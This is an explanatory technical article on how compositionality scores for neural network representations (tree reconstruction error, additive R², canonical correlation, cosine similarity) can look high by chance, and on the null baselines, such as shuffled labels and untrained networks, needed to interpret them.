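# Null baselines and controls for measuring compositionality in neural networks

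## What does a compositionality score measure, and what should it be compared with?

A language, or any other system of representations, is compositional if the whole depends only on the parts and how they combine. The meaning of "blue circle" comes from "blue", "circle" and the rule for putting an adjective before a noun. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea from the logician Gottlob Frege through twentieth-century linguistics to the current debate over whether neural networks are compositional.

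Machine learning researchers have tried to settle part of that argument by measurement. A network turns each input into a vector, or list of numbers. A compositionality score measures how well one can rebuild the vectors of whole inputs from a smaller set of vectors for their parts. The score can be high for reasons unrelated to anything the network learned, so it means little without a null baseline, the score that the same procedure gives when the structure of interest is absent by construction.

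### A grid of coloured shapes

Three colours (red, blue, green) and two shapes (circle, square) combine to make six images. A network receives an image $x$ and returns a vector $f(x)$, its representation of that image. In experiments where networks send each other messages, the representation is a string of symbols instead.

The primitives are the parts assumed to make up the images, here the colours and shapes. The experimenter chooses them in advance, and other choices are possible (one could also divide every image into a left half and a right half). A composition function computes the representation of the whole from the representations of the parts, usually by vector addition. Suppose someone fits a measurement on five of the images and then uses it to predict the vector of the green square. The green square is a held-out combination because the five images include green and squares,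 but not together.

Real studies use the same grid with more cells. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) uses, among other things, synthetic images that vary in shape, orientation, horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. With $k$ such properties and $n$ values for each, there are $n^k$ combinations but only $n \cdot k$ primitives, which is the reason to want a compositional representation.

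### Tree reconstruction error

The most general of the scores comes from Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*. It starts from a condition that formal semantics has used since Richard Montague's work around 1970. If an input $x$ consists of parts $a$ and $b$, then

$$f(x) = f(a) * f(b),$$

where $*$ is the composition function. For networks the condition runs into two problems. There is no image of blue without a shape, so $f(\text{blue})$ does not exist. And learned representations hardly ever satisfy an equation exactly. Andreas therefore treats the representations of the primitives as unknowns, searches for the best ones and reports how far they miss. The result is the tree reconstruction error (TRE), so called because the analysis of an input may be a tree, with parts inside parts:

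1. Choose a distance $\delta$ between representations and a composition function $*$.
2. Give every primitive a free vector, $\eta_{\text{blue}}$, $\eta_{\text{circle}}$ and so on, and predict each input by composing the vectors of its parts: $\hat f_\eta(\text{blue circle}) = \eta_{\text{blue}} * \eta_{\text{circle}}$.
3. Adjust all the free vectors together until the total distance between actual and predicted representations is as small as possible.
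4. Average what is left over the $n$ inputs:

$$\text{TRE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta\big(f(x_i), \hat f_{\eta^*}(x_i)\big).$$

$\eta^*$ stands for the best vectors found. A low TRE means the representations are compositional, and Andreas proves that the error is zero on every input exactly when the original condition holds.

Step 1 matters more than it seems to, because with no restriction on $*$, some composition function always brings the error to zero. The evaluator therefore has to commit to a narrow class of functions beforehand. For image concepts and two-word phrases, Andreas uses addition and cosine distance. Cosine distance ignores length, so it doesn't strictly meet the method's requirement that only identical representations have distance zero. For messages, symbol order matters and addition would discard it, so the composition function is $A\theta + B\theta'$, with the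 matrices $A$ and $B$ fitted along with the other parameters.

An example with numbers helps. Let the representation be a single number per image:

| | circle | square |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 3 |
| blue | 4 | 6 |
| green | 7 | 15 |

If we combine values by addition and measure error by absolute difference, assigning 1, 4 and 7 to the colours and 0 and 2 to the shapes reproduces five of the six cells exactly. The green square gets 9 instead of 15, an error of 6. No other assignment gives a smaller total error, so TRE, the mean error over the six cells, is 6/6 = 1.

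We can't tell from the number alone whether a TRE of 1 is low, because multiplying the whole table by ten raises TRE to 10 without changing the structure. Worse, a network that returned the same vector for every image would have a TRE of zero. Andreas trained 100 speaker-listener pairs of networks to communicate about coloured shapes, and many of the languages with low TRE did come from useless strategies, such as a speaker that sent the same message whatever it observed.

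### Additive R²

Additive R² removes the problem of scale. It is TRE with addition and squared distance, divided by the total spread of the representations and subtracted from one:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert f(x) - \hat f(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert f(x) - \bar f\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the sum of the fitted vectors for the parts of $x$ and $\bar f$ is the mean representation. A value of 1 means that sums of parts reproduce everything. For the constant network the denominator is zero and the score does not exist, which is a better answer than "perfectly compositional".

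This version needs no search. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) shows that averages give the best additive fit on a complete grid. For example, the vector for green is the mean over all green images minus the mean over all images. In the table, the overall mean is 6, the colour effects are −4, −1 and +5, and the shape effects are −2 and +2. The squared errors add up to 12 and the squared deviations from the overall mean add up to 120, so R² is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

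That figure may be misleading. Minimising squared error spreads the one exception over the whole table, so the prediction for the green square now misses by only 2. If we hold out that cell and fit the other five, which are perfectly additive, the prediction is again 9, a miss of 6. The original fit also used four free parameters to match six numbers, so it would have accounted for some of the variation even if the entries were random. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) use the held-out version as their standard test in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They remove one combination of attributes, solve for the attribute vectors on the rest, predict the missing vector and check, among other things, whether the true vector is the prediction's nearest neighbour.

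The fitted vector for green is not the network's output for the word "green". It is also not unique until we centre the vectors, because adding any constant vector to all the colours and subtracting it from all the shapes leaves their sums unchanged. Trager and colleagues call the centred vectors "ideal words". Published R² values may not be directly comparable, because papers prepare the representations differently. Uselis and colleagues, for example, first discard directions that their linear classifiers do not use, then rescale the rest so that a few dominant directions cannot inflate R².

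### Three claims behind one number

Someone who reads "additive R² of 0.90" may conclude that the representation has additive structure, that training produced it, or that the network uses it. People easily confuse these conclusions, and each requires a different comparison.

The claim about structure is geometric. In the grid, it means that changing red to blue shifts the vector by about the same amount for every shape. The score should be compared with the same measurement on vectors unrelated to colour and shape. If those vectors also score 0.90, the original score is not evidence of this structure.

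The structure that a compositionality score measures may already be present in the input format, and a network with random weights may pass it on. To attribute that structure to training, one has to compare the trained network with an untrained one that has the same architecture and inputs.

The claim that a network uses additive structure is causal, so no fit to recorded vectors can establish it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four conditions that are often conflated under the word "representation": an internal state carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, it is in a usable format, and the system actually uses it. A state can meet the first three conditions and still have no effect on behaviour. Additive structure is a matter of format. Showing use requires altering the activations or weights and comparing the effect on the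 output with that of similarly sized alterations chosen without regard to the proposed parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats inferring use from format as a distinct error, a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made.

The three claims can't be ranked with use as the strongest, because a claim about use can be true when the one about training is false. For example, a network can rely on a colour direction that came from the input and that training never changed.

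### What each control keeps and what it breaks

The salmon in that title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity using a standard analysis. A control for a compositionality score works on the same principle. Researchers rerun the full analysis after removing one ingredient, and the important choice is which one to remove.

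An untrained-network control replaces the learned weights with random ones and keeps the architecture, inputs and measurement the same. A shuffled-label control keeps the trained network and all the vectors and labels, but breaks the pairing between vectors and labels. Guo and colleagues do this by permuting the rows of their attribute table. A wrong-structure control keeps the pairing too, but gives the measurement an incorrect analysis of each input, such as a sentence with its words grouped into the wrong phrases. A random-code control keeps the inputs and the set of possible messages, but assigns each input a message without regard to the input's parts.

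Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property such as a word's part of speech off a representation, need a different control. Uselis and colleagues note that a powerful enough readout could make any encoder look compositional by memorizing its outputs, as long as the encoder gives different inputs different vectors. To check for memorization, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use a control task that keeps the representations and the set of possible answers but gives each word in the vocabulary a random answer. The probe can succeed on this task only by memorizing. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

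The rotation control is used in experiments that alter activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, remove subsets of the terms in this sum and test whether the effects on the model's behaviour are additive. As a control, they apply random rotations that preserve the subspace and the sum of all the terms, and change only the individual directions.

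### Words that invite confusion

"Trivial" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. A trivial decomposition fits well, but the method would find parts that fit as well in almost any representation. Controls are meant to detect this. In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) use "trivially compositional" for a code in which a complex message means the intersection of what its parts mean. For example, "blue circle" means the things that are both blue and circles. "Biggest apple" and "good cook" are not intersections of this kind, since a good cook need not be a good person. Calling such a code "intersective" avoids confusing the two meanings. An intersective code can be a real discovery, and a code may score poorly under addition only because it combines its parts by a richer rule.

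The other confusion is between mechanism and behaviour. The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language of ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another might have memorized a hundred separate meanings, and both would behave the same way on those sentences. Evans thought we could tell them apart by inspecting their internal states, or by introducing a new name in one sentence and checking whether each speaker understands it in others.

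Structural compositionality is assessed by inspecting a network's internals. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) uses the term for a network that handles the subtasks of a task in separable parts of its weights, so that removing the part that detects "inside" leaves the detection of "touching" largely intact. Compositional generalization is assessed through behaviour, by testing whether the network performs correctly on combinations missing from training. A network can fail this test and still have separable parts. Lepori and colleagues describe a system that represents colour and shape separately but calls a blue circle red because it assigns blue things a low prior probability.

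A model's success on a compositional task is also weak evidence of how it solved the task. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested language models on two-step tasks, such as finding the birth year of a film's director. In some tasks, the intermediate answer was clearly visible inside the model before the final one, but this was not so in the film task, even when the model got the year right. Across tasks, the visibility of the intermediate answer was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2$ = 0.22 in a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model).

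Uselis and colleagues prove a link between geometry and generalization under strong conditions. For two-valued properties and linear classifiers trained in the standard way, the representations must be exactly additive if the classifiers get every combination right and assign the same probabilities whichever permitted subset of combinations they were trained on. Andreas's speakers and listeners do not meet these conditions, and their results were mixed. Languages with lower TRE lost less reward on object pairs missing from training, but they also tended to earn less reward overall. Listeners scored 0.61 on the new pairs with a language whose TRE was 4.30, and 0.59 with one whose TRE was 2.96.

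## Why can unstructured representations look compositional?

In the table of coloured shapes, addition reached an R² of 0.90 even though the green square broke the pattern. Much of that score would have appeared even if the six numbers were unrelated to colour or shape, and simple algebra gives the exact amount. Similar arguments apply to the other common measures. Under certain conditions, most of them give any representation a perfect or nearly perfect score.

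### A composition function that is really a lookup table

The most extreme case is TRE with an unrestricted composition function, which can always reach zero. The proof by Andreas takes one line. Suppose that no two inputs share the same analysis, so the data contain only one blue circle, one green square and so on. Give every primitive a different vector and define the function case by case:

$$\eta_{\text{green}} * \eta_{\text{square}} = f(\text{green square}), \qquad \eta_{\text{blue}} * \eta_{\text{circle}} = f(\text{blue circle}), \;\dots$$

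This "function" is a lookup table with one entry per input. It reproduces random vectors as exactly as additive ones, so zero error gives no information about the network. Andreas therefore insists on restricting the function in advance, especially when it has fitted parameters, which are a natural choice when nobody knows the right form.

For inputs with two parts, the fitted matrices in $A\theta + B\theta'$, the form Andreas uses for messages, add only limited freedom. If the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are primitives, the primitive vectors can be linearly independent, and suitable matrices $A$ and $B$ can then map each of them to any vector. The result is the same as addition with one free vector for "blue" in first position and another for "blue" in second position. This is still far less flexible than a lookup table, because the contribution of "blue" cannot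 depend on the shape that comes with it.

### Mean, single parts and interactions

Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, describe what lies between addition and the lookup table. On a complete grid, any representation splits in exactly one way into a mean, a term for each single property and terms for combinations of properties. For colour $c$ and shape $s$,

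$$f(c,s) = \bar f + u(c) + v(s) + w(c,s).$$

The terms $u(c)$ and $v(s)$ are the colour and shape effects of the best additive fit, and the interaction $w(c,s)$ is what remains after subtracting that fit. For the green square, the interaction is 15 − 6 − 5 − 2 = 2.

With $k$ properties there is a term for every pair, every triple and so on:

$$f(z) = \sum_{I \subseteq \{1,\dots,k\}} f_I(z_I), \qquad f_I(z_I) = \sum_{J \subseteq I} (-1)^{|I|-|J|}\, \bar f(z_J).$$

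Here $z_I$ lists the values of the properties in the set $I$, and $\bar f(z_J)$ is the average over all items that share the values $z_J$. A representation is additive exactly when every term for two or more properties is zero. The smallest example is the word analogy between woman, man, queen and king, where the interaction term of "woman" is (woman − man − queen + king)/4. This term is zero when the step from man to woman equals the step from king to queen.

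Trager and colleagues also count the dimensions of each term. In each coordinate, the number of free parameters in the term for a set of properties is the product of $n_i - 1$ over those properties, where $n_i$ is the number of values of property $i$. A 10×10×10 grid has 1 parameter for the mean, 27 for single properties, 243 for pairs and 729 for triples, for a total of 1,000, which is also the number of items. A composition function that allows every interaction is therefore the same as Andreas's lookup table, with one parameter per item.

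### Too many primitives for too few items

Let there be $N$ items, and let an additive fit have $p$ independent parameters per coordinate besides the mean. Now shuffle the labels. The average R² over all possible shuffles is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{p}{N-1},$$

for any representation that is not constant and whatever its dimension.

After we subtract the mean, the $N$ values of a single coordinate can vary in only $N-1$ independent directions, because they must sum to zero. An additive fit reproduces the variation in $p$ of those directions. Under a random shuffle, each direction contains the same share of the variation on average, so the fit reproduces an average of $p/(N-1)$ of it. This average is the same for every coordinate, and R² is a weighted average over coordinates, so the expected R² is also $p/(N-1)$, regardless of the representation's dimension.

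Let $F$ be the centred $N \times d$ matrix of representations and $H$ the projection onto the fitted directions. Then $R^2 = \operatorname{tr}(F^\top H F)/\operatorname{tr}(F^\top F)$, and a shuffle replaces $H$ by $P^\top H P$ for a permutation matrix $P$. The average of $P^\top H P$ over all permutations is unchanged when the items are reordered, and it sends constant columns to zero, so it must be a multiple of the matrix that subtracts the mean. That matrix has trace $N-1$ and $H$ has trace $p$, so the multiple is $p/(N-1)$.

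For $k$ properties with $m$ values each, the formula becomes $k(m-1)/(m^k-1)$.

| Grid | Items | Parameters besides the mean | Average R² with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3×2 | 6 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 6×6 | 36 | 10 | 0.29 |
| 10×10×10 | 1,000 | 27 | 0.03 |

The coloured shapes are the 3×2 case, so meaningless labels would give an average R² of 0.60, compared with the 0.90 observed. Individual shuffles can be far from that average. If arrangements that differ only by renaming the colours and shapes count as the same, there are 60 ways to place the six numbers in the grid, and their R² ranges from 0.19 to 0.93. Three of the 60 reach 0.90, including the original. The range is narrower for representations that vary about equally in many directions, because R² then averages over more directions.

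Rescaling the score so that the chance average becomes 0 and a perfect fit stays at 1 gives the adjusted R² of statistics textbooks:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = \frac{R^2 - \frac{p}{N-1}}{1 - \frac{p}{N-1}} = 1 - (1-R^2)\,\frac{N-1}{N-1-p}.$$

The score for the coloured shapes is 0.75, but it pools colour and shape. Of the total squared deviation of 120, colour accounts for 84, shape for 24 and the interaction for 12. Shape has one of the five available directions and accounts for one fifth of the variation, which is what shuffled labels would give it on average, so everything above chance in the score comes from colour.

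Held-out prediction is a stricter test. On a complete grid, leaving an item out of the fit multiplies its error by $N/(N-1-p)$. This factor is 3 for the coloured shapes, so the miss on the green square grew from 2 to 6. Held-out R² compares these errors with the errors from guessing the mean of the other items. For the coloured shapes, it is 0.375, down from 0.90 when every item is included in the fit. With shuffled labels, held-out R² averages $-p/(N-1-p)$, which is −1.5 for this grid and −0.4 for a 6×6 grid. A random code therefore does worse on average than guessing the mean, because its fitted vectors consist of noise from the other items.

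The difference matters at the sizes researchers use. Guo and colleagues group 2,458 sentences by the concepts they mention, such as a location or a film genre, and get 90 combinations of 47 concepts. An ordinary fit of 47 concept vectors to the 90 group averages would have a chance R² of up to 47/89, or 0.53. Their film viewers form a grid of two genders and seven age groups, which gives a chance R² of up to 7/13, or 0.54. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving each combination out of the fit before predicting it.

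### Why a good additive fit is not automatic

Uselis and colleagues argue that a representation need not be additive, even if a linear classifier reads every property from it without error. Nothing guarantees that $n \cdot k$ vectors can account for $n^k$ points. They construct examples with two properties in a three-dimensional space, where classification is always perfect but R² ranges from 0.32 to 0.83. A classifier divides the space into cells, one for each combination, and is correct as long as each point lies in the right cell. Moving the points within their cells ruins additivity but leaves accuracy at 100%. Adding more values per property does not help, because the new cells can always be thin or oddly shaped.

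Whether chance additivity matters depends on the size of the grid. On a 2×2 grid, two thirds of the variation is additive by chance, while on a grid of thousands of items almost none is. Uselis and colleagues report scores of 0.4 to 0.6 for pretrained vision models and 0.12 to 0.42 for their random baseline. The number of free parameters can't explain either result, because the chance R² is only 0.003 for their smallest dataset and 0.0002 for their largest, which has 180,000 combinations and 43 free parameters per coordinate. The random baseline's scores probably come from regularities in the images that a network with random weights preserves.

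Exact additivity can also have a probabilistic meaning, which a parameter count doesn't capture. Trager and colleagues prove that it corresponds to statistical independence in models that turn inner products into probabilities with a softmax, as language models do in their last step. If such a model treats two properties of its output as independent for every input, and the input vectors span the whole space, then the interaction terms between those properties in the output vectors must be zero.

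### More dimensions than items

Adding dimensions does not change the average R² under shuffling, but it can make canonical correlation unreliable. This method, the first of the two tests that Guo and colleagues use, finds the weighted sum of label columns and the weighted sum of vector coordinates that correlate most strongly across the items. With added dimensions, even a correlation of 1 may not show that the vectors encode the labels linearly.

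Each label column and each coordinate is a list of $N$ numbers. Once centred, all these lists lie in a space of $N-1$ dimensions. The label columns span a subspace of dimension $r_A$ (the rank of the centred label matrix), and the coordinates span one of dimension $r_U$. If

$$r_A + r_U > N - 1,$$

the two subspaces must overlap, just as two planes through the same point in ordinary space must share a line. Any list of numbers in the overlap is both a weighted sum of labels and a weighted sum of coordinates, so the highest canonical correlation is exactly 1. The argument never uses the fact that the labels are correct.

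Guo and colleagues ran this test on two sentence encoders but left out Llama because of its high dimensionality, which they plan to reduce in later work for efficiency and stability. A stronger reason to leave it out is that Llama's sentence vectors have 4,096 dimensions, while 2,458 centred sentences can vary in only 2,457 directions. Unless the vectors are degenerate, they span all of these directions, so every canonical correlation equals 1 whether the labels are true, shuffled or random. For the same reason, a linear classifier could fit any labels for these sentences. This problem also affects the toy example that Guo and colleagues use to explain the method, which has four users with three-dimensional vectors.

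Below the threshold, the inflation is milder but still large. By the same averaging argument, the mean squared canonical correlation under shuffling is $r_U/(N-1)$ when the labels have the smaller rank. The OpenAI embeddings in the study have 1,536 dimensions by default, which gives a mean square of 0.63, so correlations of around 0.8 are normal for shuffled labels. The smaller SBERT encoder has 384 dimensions, which gives 0.16. One should therefore compare a canonical correlation with its permuted counterpart, as Guo and colleagues do, rather than with zero.

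### A large shared mean, or one dominant property

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, has a simpler weakness. Suppose every representation is the sum of the same mean vector $\mu$ and an individual deviation of typical length $s$, and the deviations point in unrelated directions. Two such vectors have a cosine of roughly

$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + s^2}.$$

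If the mean is three times as long as the deviations, this value is 0.90, and if it is ten times as long, 0.99. A prediction can therefore score well by getting only the mean right.

This happened when Guo and colleagues tested BERT, a language model, before any training. Predictions for held-out concept combinations had an average cosine of 0.9884 with the true vectors, compared with 0.9882 when the labels were permuted. A large shared component can also hide real structure. A retrieval test on the same vectors, which depends on small differences, did distinguish real labels from permuted ones.

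The effect also makes it hard to interpret measurements taken during training. In one experiment, Andreas trained a network to recognize visual concepts such as "green with heavy stroke" from two example images, and tracked TRE with cosine distance. The error started low, rose and then fell again, so the first checkpoint alone would have made the untrained network look compositional. Andreas attributes the low initial error to representations that hardly distinguished the inputs.

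Subtracting the mean before taking cosines removes the problem. R² already includes this subtraction, but it can also be misleadingly high when one property accounts for most of the variance. Uselis and colleagues construct a two-dimensional representation that encodes the first of two properties but has only noise in place of the second, and its R² is still 0.991. They then whiten the vectors, rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction, which lowers R² to 0.564. This score is a little above one half because it averages one dimension that fits perfectly with another that fits only as well as noise does. A whitened R² near 0.5 can therefore mean either that every dimension is about half additive or that only half of the dimensions are additive, but fully so.

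Whitening also fails when there are too many dimensions relative to the number of items. If the centred vectors span all $N-1$ directions and whitening gives those directions equal variance, every labelling scores exactly $p/(N-1)$, including the correct one. Uselis and colleagues avoid this problem because they first project onto the few directions their classifiers use, and they have tens of thousands of items.

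### Directions that are perpendicular by chance

Many accounts of compositional structure predict that different properties occupy perpendicular directions. In high dimensions, random directions are also nearly perpendicular, so a cosine near zero is weak evidence of learned structure. The inner product of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions is a sum of $d$ terms, each with mean 0 and variance $1/d^2$. The sum has variance $1/d$, so a typical cosine is $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.02 in 2,048 dimensions.

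This point was central to a dispute about language models. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, study the vectors a model assigns to its vocabulary tokens to score possible next words. They define the vector for a category such as "animal" as one along which moving the model's state should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. If such vectors exist, the animal vector must be perpendicular to the differences mammal − animal and mammal − bird. Park and colleagues tested the theory on Google's Gemma 2B, after whitening its 2,048-dimensional token vectors, using categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind.

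*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, published on a forum in 2024 and at a conference in 2025) calls these results trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on categories of emotions and on five nonsense categories, each with around a hundred unrelated objects. They also ran it on animal categories with random token vectors in place of the trained ones. The plots showed the same right angles each time. The solid figures that Park and colleagues draw with category vectors as corners also appeared each time, because any four vectors in general position form a tetrahedron, whatever they represent.

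The critics illustrate the argument with six tokens, $a$ to $f$, whose vectors are perpendicular and of length one. Declare $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be "bleggs" and $a$ alone to be a "lant". The blegg vector is the average $(a+b+c)/3$ and the lant vector is $a$. Then

$$\text{blegg} \cdot (\text{lant} - \text{blegg}) = \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = 0,$$

exactly as the theory predicts for a real hierarchy. (The critics write the sum where the relation needs the average, but the definition of Park and colleagues prescribes the length of the average, so the example stands.) Whitening pushes token vectors towards this situation. It can't get there completely in Gemma, which has far more tokens than dimensions, but chance makes up most of the difference.

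A co-author of the original paper replied in the comments under an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. The co-author conceded that the original paper's first version had too few baselines, but disputed the plot in which joy looked perpendicular to sadness, because the critics had never estimated a vector for joy. When that vector was estimated properly, its cosine with sadness was 0.22. The cosine between sadness and the difference sadness − joy was 0.68, which is not close to a right angle.

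That second figure shows that chance does not fully explain the right angles. If two vectors $x$ and $y$ are unrelated and equally long, $x$ is nearly perpendicular to $y$, but its cosine with $y - x$ is about −0.71 because $x$ occurs in both. Chance can therefore explain a right angle between animal and mammal − bird, where no vector occurs twice, but not one between animal and mammal − animal. Consistent with this, the right angles disappeared in the new baselines when the authors paired categories with random parents.

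Shuffling the token vectors while keeping the category lists did not remove the right angles, even though a "child" might now contain dog, sandwich and running, and its "parent" those three words plus France, scientist and diamond. As in the blegg example, any set of nearly perpendicular tokens produces the right angle when the parent includes its child's words. Estimating parent and child from separate sets of words removed this overlap, and the right angles then disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. The critics were right that the original plots could not distinguish meaning from arithmetic, but the split-data comparison is good evidence that Gemma's token vectors reflect the hierarchy.

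Words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, this tendency alone arranges word vectors from coarse to fine. The leading directions of variation separate plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The paper finds this pattern in both Gemma 2B and word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence. The hierarchical geometry is real, but it doesn't require exactly perpendicular concept directions or any mechanism in the model devoted to hierarchies.

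## What does comparison with an untrained network show?

Comparison with an untrained network tests whether training produced a structure, since random weights can pass on additive structure from the inputs. If a trained network and its random counterpart both reach an R² of 0.9, both representations are additive, but the score is no evidence that training produced the additive structure.

### Additive codes from random weights

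The simplest example needs no network. Give every word a random vector and represent a phrase by the average of its words' vectors:

$$f(\text{blue circle}) = \tfrac12 r_{\text{blue}} + \tfrac12 r_{\text{circle}}.$$

Additive R² is exactly 1, TRE with addition is exactly 0, and predictions for held-out combinations are perfect. The structure is real, since replacing "blue" with "red" shifts the vector by the same amount whatever the shape. But the vectors contain no information about meaning ("red" is no closer to "blue" than to "circle"), and "dog bites man" gets the same vector as "man bites dog".

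A linear layer preserves an additive code whatever its weights, because $W(a+b) = Wa + Wb$ for any matrix $W$. Xie, Morcos and colleagues confirmed this in *COAT* (2022) for their compositionality score, the Compositional Object Algebra Test. They multiplied a list of the attributes of every object in a scene by a random full-rank matrix, and the score was a perfect 1 before and after.

Real networks also have nonlinear steps. A common one, the ReLU, sets negative values to zero. Suppose a layer has very many units, random weights, a ReLU and no biases. If the angle between two inputs is $\theta$, a standard calculation gives the cosine between the outputs:

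$$\kappa = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

More similar inputs still give more similar outputs, but all pairs move closer together. Perpendicular inputs have a cosine of 0.32 after one such layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten. Random weights therefore add the large shared component that makes raw cosine scores misleading.

The same formula shows how much additivity survives. Let each input be a list with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. Two inputs have a cosine of ½ if they share one property and 0 if they share neither. Write $\kappa_{1/2}$ and $\kappa_0$ for the cosines between the corresponding outputs, and scale the outputs to length one. On a large grid almost all pairs share nothing, so the mean output has squared length $\kappa_0$, and the mean over all items of one colour has squared length $\kappa_{1/2}$. Colour and shape each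 account for the difference between the two, which gives

$$R^2 \approx \frac{2(\kappa_{1/2} - \kappa_0)}{1 - \kappa_0}.$$

An untrained network scores 0.85 after one layer, 0.75 after two and 0.67 after three, on a grid where shuffled labels would score near zero. These scores come entirely from the inputs, which already listed colour and shape separately.

### A random baseline for vision models

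An image's properties are not given to a network as separate inputs, so only an experiment can show how much additive structure a random vision network inherits. Uselis and colleagues ran one for three families of pretrained models: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. They measured R² on PUG-Animal (rendered animals), dSprites (simple flat shapes) and MPI3D (objects on a robot arm).

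For the baseline, they randomly initialized the architecture of one CLIP-style model, OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, and trained linear classifiers on its outputs. After the projection and whitening described earlier, every trained model scored higher than the random one on every dataset (0.4 to 0.6 against 0.12 to 0.42).

The two ranges overlap slightly, so a score of about 0.4 without a baseline for the same dataset is no evidence of learned structure. The baseline also uses only one architecture, ViT-L/14. A trained ViT-L/14 differs from it only in weights, but a DINO model or a smaller CLIP model also differs in architecture, which could account for some of the difference in score. Comparing each model with an untrained copy of itself would rule this out and take little compute.

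The choice of baseline matters even more for the angles between properties. Uselis and colleagues predict that colour and shape should vary in perpendicular directions. In the trained models, the average cosine was 0.09 to 0.12 between directions for different properties and 0.53 to 0.55 between directions for the same property. Directions in the random network were also more similar within properties than across them, but the average cosine across properties was 0.32.

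Unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions, the output size of a ViT-L/14, typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The trained models' directions are further from perpendicular than this, but much closer to it than the random network's. Only the comparison with the random network bears on training, because training starts from a random transformation of the inputs rather than from unrelated vectors, and here that transformation left the properties substantially entangled.

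Uselis and colleagues also tested whether additive models generalize better. They trained a classifier for each property on 10% of the combinations and tested it on a different 10%. On all three datasets, models with a higher R² were more accurate on the new combinations. The pattern held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%. The random network had low R² and low accuracy, so Uselis and colleagues conclude that dimensionality and scale do not explain the correlation.

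That conclusion is reasonable for artifacts that would have given the random network a high R². But a single point in the bottom corner of a plot also strengthens a correlation by itself, so the evidence has to come from differences among the trained models. Even those differences would not show that additivity causes better generalization, because better training may increase both. R² and accuracy are also measured with the same classifiers, and classifiers that fit poorly would pick out noisy directions, which could lower both.

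### Scores that change during training

Saved checkpoints let us compare a network at intermediate stages of training, as well as before and after. Guo and colleagues followed a BERT model from its random initial weights to two million training steps. They represented each sentence by the vector of the special token that BERT places at its start, and ran the held-out test described earlier at each checkpoint. Every column below comes from their published figures except the fifth, which is the difference between the two cosines divided by the largest possible difference (one minus the permuted cosine).

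| Training steps | Cosine, real labels | Cosine, permuted labels | Gain relative to permuted | Share of possible gain | True vector among five nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9884 | 0.9882 | 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 20,000 | 0.8787 | 0.7722 | 13.8% | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 40,000 | 0.8773 | 0.7724 | 13.6% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 0.9201 | 0.8323 | 10.5% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9545 | 0.9149 | 4.3% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
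| 2,000,000 | 0.9538 | 0.9094 | 4.9% | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The untrained model has a higher cosine for real labels than any trained checkpoint, and its squared prediction error of 29 is lower than that of any trained checkpoint up to 100,000 steps. From 20,000 steps onward, the cosine rises from 0.88 to 0.95 and the error falls from 65 to 21. But the cosine for permuted labels also rises, from 0.77 to 0.91, so the sentence vectors are becoming more alike in general. Guo and colleagues conclude from the raw cosine and error that compositionality increases steadily with training, but these scores don't correct for the general rise in similarity.

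As a share of the maximum possible, the gain over permutation stays between 0.46 and 0.52 from 20,000 steps to the end. The gain relative to permutation shrinks from 13.8% to 4.9%, but this doesn't show a decline in additivity, because a permuted cosine of 0.91 limits the relative gain to at most 10%. Most plausibly, something changed early and this measure of additivity has been roughly flat since.

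In the retrieval scores (last column), the true vector is among the five nearest 44% of the time for the untrained BERT, as often as for the same model after a million training steps. Guessing would succeed about 6% of the time, since there are 90 combinations of concepts, and Guo and colleagues report 4% to 5% with permuted labels for three other encoders. The untrained embeddings therefore carry information about which concepts a sentence mentions, although the paper says they do not capture conceptual relationships.

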